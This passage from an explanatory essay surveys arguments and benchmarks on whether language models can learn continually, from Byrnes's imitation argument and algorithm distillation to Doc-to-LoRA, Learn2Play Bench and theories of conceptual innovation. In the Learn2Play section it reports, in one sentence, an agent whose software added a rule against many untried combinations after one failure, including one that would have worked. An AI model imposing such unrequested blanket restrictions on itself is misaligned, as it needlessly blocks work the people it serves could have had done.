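Byrnes accepts that an ideal imitator could do it. Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that considers every possible program, would eventually find the deep Q network's own learning program. Training a transformer, by contrast, can only find the closest match among the things a transformer can compute. Byrnes adds that even ambitious automated searches for new learning algorithms choose among options that can be specified in about 100 bits, far less information than the code of a real learning algorithm contains.

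If a model can write out its reasoning, the fourth premise depends on how much it would have to write. Such a model can carry out any efficient procedure, so in principle it could write down every weight of the deep Q network after every update. For a network with a million weights and a million updates, that is 10¹² numbers. At one token per number, that is about four million times what fits in a context window of 256,000 tokens. But the model might not need to copy every update. One reader of the essay objected that a rough approximation would be enough, as long as it kept improving. Byrnes gives reasons to doubt that training would produce such an approximation, but he doesn't prove that it wouldn't.

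He says he is not claiming that language models are stupid or that they cannot lead to superintelligence, and he takes no position on how far today's leading models depend on imitation. He also doesn't rule out a system that keeps retraining a language model on new experience, but he says the procedure that changes the weights would do the learning in that system.

In his replies to readers, Byrnes argues that reinforcement learning on checkable answers can't teach a model with fixed weights to keep learning either, because the same obstacle applies to any training method. He also doubts that a closed group of language models could invent useful concepts and train them into their own weights, but treats that as a separate question.

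### Linear algebra from a textbook

Byrnes illustrates the limits of a context window with another thought experiment. A developer removes linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from a model's training data, trains the model, and then puts one or more linear algebra textbooks in its context window. Byrnes strongly predicts that the model could not extend the subject or answer hard questions that the books do not answer.

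Linear algebra is the mathematics of vectors and matrices, and its concepts depend heavily on one another. For instance, an eigenvector is a vector that a matrix only stretches or shrinks, so understanding eigenvectors requires knowing how a matrix acts on a vector. A typical sentence in the textbook relates one unfamiliar concept to another. In a single forward pass, the model must understand this material well enough to write one useful token. Each layer can build only on the layers below it, and Byrnes thinks understanding the subject takes more successive steps than the model has layers.

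Writing that token doesn't change the weights. Byrnes argues that on the next pass the model sees the books "with fresh eyes", along with a note that it understands no better than the books. He thinks the model would fail just as badly if it also had the notes that Arthur Cayley and Hermann Grassmann made while developing the subject in the 19th century.

A human student with the same books and a notepad would need weeks or months, but her brain would change as she worked. A sentence that meant nothing in the first week would make sense later, and so would her own notes. Sending those notes back to her earlier self would help very little, because her earlier self would still have to do the learning.

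When Byrnes described the test in March 2026, he said nobody had run it. Later work with models trained only on old texts comes closer. He sees indirect support for his account in the billions of dollars that companies spend each year on training data, and in models' difficulties with private software projects whose many connected parts resemble nothing on the internet. Both facts fit his account, but they would also fit a model that can learn new concepts from its context window, but only inefficiently.

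### Can notes carry understanding?

One reader replied that written notes get around the limited number of layers. The model can write down whatever its top layers compute, and its bottom layers can read it on the next pass. After much work, a model might work out that a matrix is a rule for moving every point in space. Once it has written that down, later passes can start from the explanation and use their layers for the next idea.

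Byrnes answered that textbooks already contain such explanations. If some text could make eigenvectors clear to the model within one pass, a good textbook could contain it, and he claims that no such text exists. The reader agreed that this would settle the matter if true, but thought a suitable text might well exist for a model of the near future. The reader suggested that reinforcement learning could reward a model for finding explanations that suit its own layers, trying several and noticing when one has not helped. The reader conceded that current models are bad at this and that the process could be very inefficient, but added that human development of linear algebra was inefficient too.

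The disagreement depends on how much of the subject a model must understand to take a single step. For example, multiplying the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) by the vector (1, 1) gives (3, 3), because 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3 and 1 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 3. The result is three times the original vector, so (1, 1) is an eigenvector. A model that had written itself the rule could do this with arithmetic alone, much as the models in Liang and colleagues' string puzzles worked from a written record of the current state. Byrnes grants that a model could follow instructions this way, but does not count it as understanding.

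Recognizing that eigenvectors would help is harder when the problem doesn't mention them. The model has to connect the problem with an idea somewhere in hundreds of pages before it can write that idea down. Byrnes's argument is strongest here. But a model can also search in writing, for example by going through the chapters one at a time and checking whether each applies. Experiments would have to show whether that is enough.

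### When stored activations act like weights

The phrase "fresh eyes" also exaggerates how much a model starts over on each pass. The software stores activations from every layer for each token in the context window, so on a new pass each layer can use what the layers below it computed at every earlier position. In *Memento*, Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues taught models to summarise blocks of their own reasoning and then erase them. The models still used traces of the erased blocks that remained in the stored activations.

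Some of the replies to Byrnes go further and treat these stored activations as a kind of changeable weights. The comparison is exact in linear attention, a variant that Bonnet, Lohoff and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Remember, Learn, and Forget in Attention-Based Models*, describe. It replaces the growing store with a table of numbers S of fixed size. For each token the network computes a key k, which serves as an address, and a value v, the content to store there. It then updates the table and reads from it with a query q:

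S_new = S_old + v kᵀ,  output = S_new q.

The network multiplies S by q just as it would multiply a weight matrix by its input, so reading a text changes how the network responds. The table can also forget, because entries with overlapping keys interfere with each other. If the network stores v₁ under k₁ and v₂ under k₂, and the keys have length 1 and a dot product of 0.5, looking up k₁ returns v₁ + 0.5v₂ instead of v₁. Bonnet and colleagues therefore call writing to S a continual-learning problem in its own right.

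Ordinary transformers can also use activations in place of weights. In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) trained a small set of stored activations on a long text in advance, so that a model could reuse them for many requests. This only partly supports Byrnes's critics, because a training procedure had to optimise the activations first, which is close to what he says real learning requires.

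Stored activations do not remove the limit on serial depth either. In a transformer, information can pass from a high layer to a lower one only through a written token. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, one token carries at most about 17 bits, while the top layer outputs thousands of numbers. The next pass has to rebuild the idea from the words. People's notes carry just as little information, but the people who read them have changed in the meantime.

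### A limit of imitation or of transformers?

Another reader disagreed with Byrnes about the cause, arguing that the limit comes from the transformer architecture and has little to do with imitation. A transformer with D layers can carry out at most about D successive learning updates in one forward pass, regardless of its context length or training. A recurrent network, which carries an internal state forward and revises it at every step, could in principle keep learning for as long as it ran. A third reader suggested a smaller change, feeding the last layer's output for the previous token into the first layer.

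Byrnes accepts that a recurrent network with a billion numbers in its state could, in principle, imitate the weight updates of another learner. But he thinks training would never find such a network, and that the network would need many orders of magnitude more computation than the learner it was imitating.

Byrnes's conclusion therefore rests on two separate arguments. The argument from serial depth is about architecture, so it might not apply to new architectures. The argument that training will not produce a learner inside a network applies to every architecture, but it depends on Byrnes's own judgment about training methods and cost. He also agrees that writing removes the formal limit on depth, so the first argument does not prove impossibility for a model that can write.

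### Models that imitate learning

Research on in-context reinforcement learning seems to contradict Byrnes directly. Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, define it as solving new tasks without changing any weights, by using the record of earlier actions and observations as context. The best-known method is algorithm distillation, from Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*. A conventional learner, the teacher, practises many tasks separately, and the researchers save its whole history on each one, from early fumbling to final success. A transformer, the student, then trains to predict every action from the history before it, by minimising

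loss = −Σ log P(action at time t | history before t).

Because the teacher improves over time, the student can predict the teacher's later actions well only if it also predicts the improvement. In a task called Dark Room, the student has 20 steps per attempt to find a hidden goal in a 9 × 9 grid, and the goal stays in the same place between attempts. With its weights frozen, the student explored at first and later went to the goal reliably. A comparison model trained only on expert play mostly failed to explore or learn. In a harder version with an invisible key and door, the student played almost perfectly, although it had trained on fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 possible arrangements.

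*Caution when interpreting DeepMind's In-context RL paper* argues that the student needed only a simple trick. It could go to where an earlier attempt had ended in a reward, and otherwise wander. The comparison model's failure fits this explanation, because every attempt in its training data succeeded, so it never had to respond to a lack of reward. According to the essay, strong evidence would be a student that trained on Dark Room and then learned a different kind of task, such as collecting keys to unlock boxes.

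One of Laskin and colleagues' experiments is harder to explain in this way. The student chose repeatedly among ten slot machines. The odd-numbered machines usually paid more during training, and the even-numbered ones usually paid more in the test. A student that had memorised where rewards tend to be would have done badly, but this one did nearly as well as its teacher. It seems to have learned a general rule for trying machines and favouring the ones that pay. However, the teacher's rule depends only on each machine's average payout and how often the learner has tried it. A transformer can work out both from the whole history at once, so the experiment does not test whether a frozen model can reproduce a long chain of updates.

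The student also learned in fewer steps than its teacher, but faster learning is weak evidence of learning how to learn. Byrnes compares the student to someone who watches a friend spend an hour working out how to beat a video game boss, then beats it in five minutes. That person has learned how to beat the boss, but not how to work out a strategy. When Laskin and colleagues kept only every tenth episode of one teacher's history, the student again learned faster than the teacher, as one would expect if it were copying a sped-up history.

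A reader offered a counterexample from *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents* (Kirsch, 2023), which randomly scrambled the students' training data to create variety and reported that the students then learned robot-control tasks they had never trained on. Byrnes asked whether a student had ever performed better than the best play in its training data. The reader pointed to a graph in which the student did far better than the teacher over 31 episodes, but Byrnes and the reader soon agreed that the student had probably trained on a much longer stretch of the teacher's history. The reader withdrew the claim about the graph and became less confident about the result on new tasks, but did not give it up.

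Another reader cited *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025), which replaces the transformer with a recurrent architecture. Byrnes objected that none of the four learning curves at the start of the paper showed the student doing better than the teacher had within its context window.

Some students do outperform their teachers. *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation* (2023) built artificial learning histories by adding noise to the behaviour of fixed policies, and students trained on these histories did better than the mediocre policies used to make them. This is evidence against the view that a student can only match what it has seen. But in two of the test tasks, Dark Room and its version with a key and door, a student can beat a mediocre teacher just by returning reliably to a place where it has already found a reward.

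Language models may also pick up some of this without special training. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2025), Demircan, Saanum and colleagues found signs of the deep Q network's learning method in the activations of Llama 3 70B as it worked on simple reinforcement-learning problems. So a transformer with fixed weights seems able to run a few steps of such learning. Byrnes accepts this, but his claim is about millions of steps.

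### An experiment that could decide it

Byrnes proposes a test in which researchers stop recording the teacher well before it has finished learning, train the student on these shortened histories and then let the student run for much longer. If the student has learned how to learn, it should keep improving past the point where the histories end, as the teacher would have done, but if it has only learned the teacher's strategies, it should level off. Laskin and colleagues trained each teacher until it had mastered its task, so their results cannot show which of these the student learned.

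A mathematical result from Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, helps to explain why the test would be informative. They show that a perfectly trained student would choose its actions according to

P(action | history) = Σ P(task | history) × P(teacher's action | history, task),

where the sum runs over all possible tasks. The student works out which task it probably faces, then does what the teacher would do with the same history. If the teacher would go on improving, so would the student. But the formula holds only for histories that could have occurred in training. If every training history stops when the teacher is still mediocre, the formula does not determine what the student does after that point. Only an experiment can show whether it continues in the teacher's way.

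Slight evidence suggests that students can handle histories longer than those they were trained on. Ma and colleagues gave a student a compressed memory and trained it on slot-machine histories with an interruption of 50 meaningless steps. It matched the teacher's method even after interruptions of 200 steps, while an ordinary student with a long context window did much worse. One of Byrnes's readers trained a small recurrent network to imitate 50 rounds of a slot-machine learner, and it kept learning until the 100th round. But both results concern simple averages, and neither student had to discover a strategy absent from its training data.

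A convincing version of the test would use tasks where better play requires new strategies, and confirm that none of those strategies appear in the shortened histories. It should also compare the student with a program that only repeats the best attempt in its context window. If the student passed, that would refute the claim that a frozen network cannot learn to learn by imitation. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the student might have been too small or trained on too few histories.

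The best language models worked out the rules of the ARC-AGI-3 games by playing them, with fixed weights. This counts against Byrnes's statement that in-context reinforcement learning has never been shown to exist in the sense that matters. But the games are short, and he could reply that their rules recombine ideas the models already had, such as mirrors and timers. The games do not require a model to learn a whole subject in which each concept builds on earlier ones.

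### How many new concepts does a job require?

Even if Byrnes is right about linear algebra, most work may not require that kind of learning. The reader who defended written notes argued that models could largely automate AI research using concepts they learned in training. Statistics, computer science and machine learning are well developed, and many useful improvements need few new ideas.

Byrnes himself makes a similar point when he explains why models succeed at software tasks that take people eight hours. He says a person who had read two billion lines of code could do these tasks by recombining what they already knew, without learning anything new. He offers this as a reason not to call the models' success learning, but it also implies that a system with enough knowledge can do much skilled work without learning.

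*Angles of attack for continual learning safety* suggests that an AI able to take over an office worker's job might not need open-ended learning in Byrnes's sense. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues more broadly that context and stored memories can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. Neither essay answers Byrnes's example of a datacenter sealed for a century, where he would expect human geniuses to develop whole new sciences. That example matters for forecasts about AI replacing science as a whole, but not for forecasts about office work or the next few years of AI research.

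### Sutton on learning from experience

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, made a different criticism on the Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2025. He argued that language models learn what people would say, rather than learning from the results of their own actions as an intelligent agent does. In his view, predicting the next word is not a real goal, because it does not involve changing the world. In ordinary use, a model also gets no signal about whether its answer was right, and it does not change when a user reacts unexpectedly.

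Byrnes asks whether a frozen network could run a learning process inside itself. Sutton objects to the training itself, which he says gives the model the wrong kind of information. He also doubts that imitation is a good foundation for later learning from experience. Dwarkesh Patel disagreed, arguing that knowledge from human text gives reinforcement learning a useful starting point.

The results of reasoning models support Patel. DeepSeek's base model first learned from text, and reinforcement learning then greatly improved its mathematics. During reinforcement learning, the model learned from experience in a narrow sense, because the results of its own attempts changed its weights. When Patel raised this kind of training in the interview, Sutton replied that working out mathematical consequences is very different from learning how the physical world behaves. Sutton's description still fits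 a released model, whose weights stay the same whatever the results of its actions.

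## How far memory and weight updates have closed the learning gap

Byrnes asks whether a model with fixed weights could build up a whole subject from nothing. Dwarkesh Patel wants a more ordinary ability, for an assistant to stop making the mistakes of its first week after six months of work. Developers can work on that without settling Byrnes's question, by storing experience outside the weights or by changing the weights after release. In tests from 2026, models that could consult a record of their earlier attempts improved with practice, and the best improved more than the average student. But the tests were far shorter than six months, and methods that change the weights still do not reliably preserve what the model already knew.

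### Where a system can keep its experience

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional work, covers all these methods with one formula:

(new θ, new s) = U(θ, s, e).

Here θ is the model's weights, s is everything the system stores outside them, e is the new experience, and U is the procedure that turns experience into changes. If the weights are frozen, only s can change.

| Method | What changes | Advantage | Weakness |
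|---|---|---|---|
| Longer context | The text the model reads | Keeps the full record | Costs more as it grows, and eventually fills up |
| Notes and retrieved files | Files outside the model | Outlasts the session | The model may note the wrong lesson or fail to find the right one |
| Periodic retraining | The weights, for all users | The model needs no lookup | Comes late and can damage old skills |
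| Weight changes during use | The weights, or a small addition to them | Quick and compact | Can damage old skills, and each user may need a separate version |

The damage to old skills is called catastrophic forgetting, and researchers described it in neural networks as early as 1989. It can happen even in a toy network with two weights, whose output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. With both weights at 1, the network correctly answers 2 for the input (1, 1). Training it to answer 3 for the input (1, 0) raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ at 1, because only w₁ affects that answer. The network then answers 4 for (1, 1). Weights of 3 and −1 would get both right, and training on the two examples in alternation would find them.

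The brain may use a similar remedy. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* describes a theory that the hippocampus stores a new memory quickly and the cortex then learns it slowly, mixed with other experiences. The essay argues that forgetting is less of a problem for large pretrained models than for the small networks of earlier research, because updates for different tasks overlap less in a wide network. Developers already train a model in several very different stages, which would not work if each stage wiped out the one before. Cumulative learning is a bigger weakness, according to the essay. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, but models do not reliably get this benefit in a new field.

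### Doc-to-LoRA: from a document to a weight update

Context distillation is an established way to move a document into a model's weights. One copy of the model, the teacher, answers questions with the document in its context window. Another copy, the student, gets only the questions, and training adjusts its weights until its answers match the teacher's. This works, but every document needs its own set of generated questions and its own training session. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the process took more than 100 seconds for a single short passage.

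The researchers, most of them at the Tokyo company Sakana AI, trained a second network to produce the result of distillation directly. A network that outputs weights for another network is called a hypernetwork. This one has 309 million weights and serves Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. It works as follows:

1. The frozen language model reads the document, and the software collects the activations from every layer.
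2. For each layer, the hypernetwork gathers information from all the document's tokens into eight lists of numbers.
3. It turns each list into one row of a matrix A and one column of a matrix B.
4. The software adds the product of the two matrices to one of the layer's existing weight matrices W:

W′ = W + αBA,

where α is a scaling factor learned in training.

5. The software removes the document, and the model answers questions with its altered weights.

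An update of this form is called a LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRAs are appealing because they are small. In Gemma-2-2B, W has 2,304 × 9,216 entries, about 21 million, while A and B together have 8 × (2,304 + 9,216) = 92,160, about 0.4% as many.

To train the hypernetwork, Charakorn and colleagues used about 3.2 million texts with questions. For each question, they minimised

KL( answer given question and document ‖ answer given question, with weights W′ ),

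where KL measures how far the second set of probabilities is from the first, and is zero when they match. Training took about five days on eight high-end chips. After that, the hypernetwork could process a new document in under a second.

On SQuAD, a test of questions about short passages, the altered model reached 82.5% of the score it got with the passage in its prompt. On longer documents, the equivalent figure was about 86% on one test and about half on two others. Distillation that trained on the test question itself reached about 95% and 104% on those two. A small update can therefore hold the answer to a question known in advance, but Doc-to-LoRA has to store whatever a later question might ask about.

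The method also interferes with the model's existing abilities. After the hypernetwork converted the sentence "You are a useful assistant." into weights, the model scored 0.096 on unrelated SQuAD questions, compared with 0.201 when the sentence was in its prompt instead. This is probably because every training question was about the document being converted, so the hypernetwork learned to produce weights for answering that kind of question. Adding unrelated questions to the training might fix this. Each language model also needs its own hypernetwork, and the experiments used models of at most 7 billion weights.

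Doc-to-LoRA avoids one bottleneck that affects notes, because it converts activations into weight changes without first putting them into words. Using activations from a model that processes images, it enabled a text-only model to correctly classify 75% of pictures from ten categories, compared with 10% for guessing.

The hypernetwork method is further from the kind of learning Byrnes has in mind, because it splits a long document into chunks, converts each one separately and stacks the results. If the chunks were chapters of a linear algebra textbook, the model would read chapter ten without any benefit from chapters one to nine. In principle, one could update the weights after each chapter and use the updated model to read the next, but the published experiments only test recall and short inferences from single documents.

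### Training while reading

Test-time training lets one update build on another. In a common form, the model predicts the next words of the text it is reading, measures its error and adjusts some of its weights, as in ordinary training. It then reads the next stretch of text with the adjusted weights. *Continual Learning Exam* points out that this contributes to continual learning only if the system keeps useful changes for later interactions. If the software discards them after each document, they affect only how the model processes that document.

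In November 2025, Google researchers proposed a broader scheme called nested learning, which treats a network as a set of learning processes that run at different speeds. One block of weights might change every few hundred tokens and another every few hundred thousand, so that passing details and lasting lessons are stored in different weights. In Google's tests on small models, an architecture built this way, called Hope, predicted text better than standard transformers. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* gives a biological reason to try something similar. Connections in the brain change on timescales from milliseconds to a lifetime, while a language model has a sharp boundary between its context window and its weights.

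A better architecture alone may not close the learning gap. Models train mostly on books, web pages and other finished texts, which seldom show someone failing, getting feedback and improving over weeks. A network able to retain what it learns could still lack training in deciding what is worth learning.

### Learning over a sequence of tasks

Most benchmarks can't measure learning, because each question is independent of the others. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze et al., 2026) uses sequences of related problems in six fields. In one sequence, a model answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The tables have obscure names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. The model may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher the fewer it uses, so what it learns about the database on earlier questions should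 save queries later. Halfway through, the tables get new names, which makes some of that knowledge out of date.

To separate learning from general ability, the researchers ran each system twice, once with its memory intact and once with its memory wiped after every problem. They then calculated

gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without).

A system that scores 0.2 without memory and 0.4 with it, out of a possible 1, has a gain of 25%. The best system tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in the context window, had a gain of 25.4%. When the same model kept its own notes instead, the gain was 18.2%. With GPT-5.4, the plain history had a gain of 20.1%. An elaborate memory system called ACE had a gain of only 8.6% and cost more than three times as much, while another, Mem0, matched the plain history at 20.2%.

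In his talk *Beyond Static Intelligence* (2026), Parth Asawa, a doctoral student at Berkeley, described two opposite failures. A model forecasting sales learned that its estimate was too high, lowered it, and then learned that the new one was too low. It went back to the first estimate, whereas a person would try something in between. In an epidemiology task, a system with a notepad dismissed relevant notes as belonging to a different study. Asawa suspects that such problems come from adding memory to models not designed to keep learning. He favours methods that change the weights, though his benchmark had not yet tested any.

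The 25% gain is measured against a theoretical maximum score, and the benchmark's main results include no human scores, so the gain does not mean that models learn a quarter as well as people. The models date from the spring of 2026.

*Continual Learning Exam*, from October, tests newer models on longer tasks. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 jobs, each with five linked assignments, and an agent has to pass one assignment to reach the next. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code software, passed 47.7% of all assignments and completed 23.3% of the jobs. These totals alone can't show whether the agent learned. An agent with a constant 75% chance of passing each assignment it reached would pass 46% of all assignments and complete 24% of the jobs without learning anything, though the real agent may have learned while the assignments got harder.

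### A comparison with people

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best comparison with humans. It contains 20 new text games with hidden rules that often contradict common sense. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. Agents and college students each played a game five or ten times, with 21 to 30 students per game. The agents' weights stayed fixed, so they could learn only from records of earlier rounds. The table shows scores rescaled to make the games comparable.

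| Player | Best round | Average round | Improvement from early to late rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average student | 43.6 | 31.2 | +10.4 |
| Best student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | +27.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 with no memory between rounds | 53.4 | 36.6 | −5.1 |

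The last row shows that memory, rather than luck or general ability, produced the improvement. Li, Qiu and colleagues stress that the best students reached higher peak scores than any agent, but they picked those students from 21 to 30 after seeing the scores, whereas each agent's figure is an average over three runs. The average student did far worse than the leading agents. The students were not allowed to write code, which the agents used to work out some of the rules, and some students seem to have lost interest. In one game, a top scorer made 40 test moves in the first round and none in the last.

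People did seem more willing to try something new. Consecutive rounds by the top three students were less alike than those of agents using Opus 5. After a drop in score, those students set a personal best in the next round 33% of the time, compared with 22% for the agents. The students' figure is based on only 39 cases, so chance could explain the difference. In a clearer example from the logs, one agent failed to make a gem from one combination, and its software then added a rule against many others, including one that would have worked.

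That mistake would also explain why the full record sometimes beats a summary, because a model can reread the record and reach a different conclusion. Keeping complete histories worked better than four methods that extract lessons or procedures when the model was Kimi K3, a Chinese model, but two of those methods reached higher scores than complete histories with Claude Opus 5. The choice of software mattered at least as much. Opus 5 reached 74.5 in its best rounds with OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, and 81.8 with Claude Code.

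Learning also has to carry over to new situations. In half the games, the characters or layout changed each round while the rules stayed the same. These changes cut Claude Sonnet 5's rate of improvement by more than half compared with replaying the same version, but cut Opus 5's by only about 14%. In one game, Opus 5 learned which items on a boss's desk revealed what that boss liked and applied this to new bosses, while Sonnet 5 tested each new boss from scratch.

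These results weaken the claim that models cannot learn from experience at all, but they do not cover Patel's case. Ten rounds of a game fit in a context window, whereas six months of video editing would not. The games also give a clear score after every round.

### What companies had deployed by late 2026

The leading companies mostly sell memory, not weight updates. Most chat services store notes about their users. In May 2026, Anthropic announced a feature called dreaming for the agents it hosts (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes it as a scheduled process that reviews past sessions, looks for recurring mistakes and shared preferences, and reorganises the agents' memories. Developers can approve the changes or let them happen automatically. *Continual Learning Exam* places products such as Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex near the bottom of its five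 levels of learning ability. These products still store experience by preset procedures, although the agents have begun to choose what to keep.

The coding company Cursor has retrained its Composer model on real users' sessions, with updates as often as every five hours. That is more frequent than the daily retraining that the *AI 2027* co-author imagined, but it improves one shared model and does not teach it a particular user's taste. Agents such as Claude Code do not automatically update their weights in this way. A typical session does not clearly show which actions should be reinforced, and training on everything can weaken existing skills.

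### Sample efficiency is a separate question

Continual learning is about whether improvement lasts, and sample efficiency is about how much experience that improvement takes. Someone with severe amnesia might learn a card game in ten minutes and forget it by the next day. A model that a company retrains on millions of sessions keeps its improvement, but it needs far more practice than any employee does.

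Sutskever's claim that models generalise much worse than people is mainly about the second problem. In the November 2025 interview, he compared a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours with one who does well after 100 hours, and said the second would probably have the better career. He thinks models resemble the first student but have practised one kind of problem even more, so their scores overstate what they can do elsewhere.

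The amounts of text that models and people learn from seem to support him. DeepSeek trained the base model behind R1 on 14.8 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. A person who hears or reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million by the age of 20, some 50,000 times fewer. This ratio exaggerates the difference, because the model learns many languages and professions and the person also learns from sight, touch and other people's reactions, but no plausible correction would eliminate a gap that large.

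The learning gap is smaller if one counts only the experience a learner needs after it meets a new task. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, the human baseline includes the moves people spent finding out how a game works (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). *Schema* (2026) describes a quadratic penalty for extra actions, under which an agent that needs twice as many actions as a person gets a quarter of the credit for that level. The near-perfect scores of late 2026 therefore mean that the best systems learned these games with about as few actions as people. In *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), a purpose-built agent cleared 143 of the 183 public levels and matched or beat the human baseline on 66% of the levels it cleared. The action count excludes all the computation between moves, however. In *Learn2Play Bench*, the leading agents also gained more than the average student from the same number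 of rounds.

Models need vastly more data than people to become capable, but in some new environments they then learn about as quickly as people do. Defenders of the models reply that people need less data because evolution prepared their brains over hundreds of millions of years. Sutskever accepts this for vision and movement, but doubts that it explains how people learn mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He suspects that people have a better general way of learning. Mathematics and programming may still draw on much older abilities, such as planning and a sense of space.

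The human genome holds about 750 megabytes (3 billion letters at 2 bits each), which limits what evolution can have passed on. That is far too little to hold what a language model learns from text, but plenty for a good learning procedure. If people inherit such a procedure, the evolutionary objection explains their advantage without removing it. It also suggests that developers could find such a procedure through a large search of their own. Doc-to-LoRA is a small example. Its hypernetwork needed millions of texts to learn how to store a document, but can now store a new one after processing it once.

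## What conceptual innovation is, and why models are said to lack it

Several researchers think language models only learn concepts that somebody else has formed. A system that learned quickly and remembered everything might still have this limit. The claim is hard to judge without defining "new concept", which people use for anything from a fresh metaphor to general relativity.

### Combining, exploring and transforming

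The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden defines creativity as the ability to produce ideas that are new and valuable. *Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) describes three ways people do this. They combine familiar ideas, as William Harvey did when he described the heart as a pump. They explore an accepted style of thinking for possibilities that its rules allow but nobody has noticed, which is most of what scientists do. Or they transform the style by changing its rules. Friedrich von Kekulé did this when he proposed that benzene was a ring, breaking the rule that all organic molecules are strings of carbon atoms. His proposal opened up a new branch of chemistry.

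In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, Boden compares exploring to turning off the motorway onto a small road that was already on the map, and the deepest transformations to re-routing the motorway. She also separates ideas that are new to the person from ideas that are new to history. If a girl who has never read *Macbeth* compares sleep to someone mending a torn sleeve, her idea is creative in the first sense, even though Shakespeare had it first. A language model is harder to credit in the same way, because *Macbeth* was almost certainly in its training data.

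In 2009 Boden expected combination to be the hardest of these for computers. A program can pair ideas endlessly, but picking out the interesting pairs takes the kind of knowledge adults build up over a lifetime. Language models have since been trained on far more text than any adult has read, so the dispute is now mainly about transformation.

BACON, an older family of programs, illustrates the difference. Given historical data, these programs rediscovered several laws of physics, including Kepler's third law, the rule that the square of the length of a planet's year is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the sun. But the programmers had told BACON to look for simple mathematical relationships. Boden counts its discoveries as exploration, since the greater achievement of Galileo and his successors was to ask whether nature followed mathematical patterns at all.

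### Three concepts that are hard to classify

Boden concedes that there is no sharp line between exploration and transformation, because any change of rule, however small, allows something that was impossible before. Real concepts are even harder to classify as one or the other.

Chinese mathematicians were solving systems of equations with rectangular tables of numbers about two thousand years ago. In the 1850s Arthur Cayley treated such a table, a matrix, as a single object that one can add and multiply. His rule for multiplying comes from substituting one set of equations into another, so anyone who asked how to multiply matrices could have worked it out. Under this rule, matrices can break the law AB = BA, which ordinary numbers obey. For example, if A has the rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), and B has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 0), then AB has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), but BA has the rows (0,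 0) and (0, 1). William Rowan Hamilton had already given up this law for a different kind of number in 1843, so giving it up for matrices was less of a transformation than it looks.

The angular momentum of an object moving in a circle is its mass times its speed times the circle's radius. It stays constant if nothing twists the object, so a weight on a string moves twice as fast when someone pulls the string in to half its length. A program like BACON could find this by multiplying known quantities and checking which product stays the same. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a researcher who doubts that today's models can form new concepts, once suggested a test in which developers would remove every mention of angular momentum from the training data and see whether the model could still learn to reason about it from examples. A reader predicted that a good reasoning model would notice the quantity. Benson-Tilsen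 replied that this would not greatly surprise him and that his example was badly specified. Physicists had studied angular momentum in detail long before they had the cross product, the operation that now defines it, so it was unclear how much other mathematics the developers should remove.

General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, involved every kind of step. Einstein drew an analogy between known ideas when he sought a field theory of gravity like the existing one for electromagnetism. From 1912, he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann explored the existing mathematics of curved spaces to find suitable equations. Treating gravity as the curvature of space and time changed the rules of physics. Anyone who claims that models cannot innovate therefore has to specify which step they cannot take.

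### Zahavy: models cannot make the jump

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, does specify one. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), he argues that models have mastered induction and are rapidly mastering deduction, but lack abduction. He takes these terms from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who distinguished them by what the reasoner starts from. Suppose taps run dry when the water company closes the main pipe.

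- **Deduction** goes from a rule and a case to a result. The company has closed the main, so the tap will be dry.
- **Induction** goes from cases and results to a rule. The tap has run dry every time the company closed the main, so closing it must stop the water.
- **Abduction** goes from a rule and a result to a case. The tap is dry, so perhaps the company has closed the main. This may be wrong, since the pipe could have frozen.

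Zahavy also counts inventing a new rule as abduction, and this is the part he thinks models lack. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on abduction in language models, separates generating explanations from selecting the best one. It quotes Peirce's version of abduction, in which someone observes a surprising fact C, notes that C would be a matter of course if A were true, and so has reason to suspect that A is true. Because A already appears in the second step, this pattern gives a reason to take A seriously but doesn't explain how anyone thought of it. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, Zahavy accepts that models can choose among known explanations, as a doctor does when matching symptoms to a disease, but denies that they can invent one for which no verbal template exists.

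His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. General relativity rests on principles that nobody had stated, such as the equivalence of gravity and acceleration.
2. Induction could not supply them. Newton's theory fitted the data almost perfectly, so a system that learns by reducing its errors had almost nothing to correct.
3. Deduction could not supply them either, because it only draws consequences from principles one already has.
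4. Einstein found them by abduction, by imagining a physical experience.
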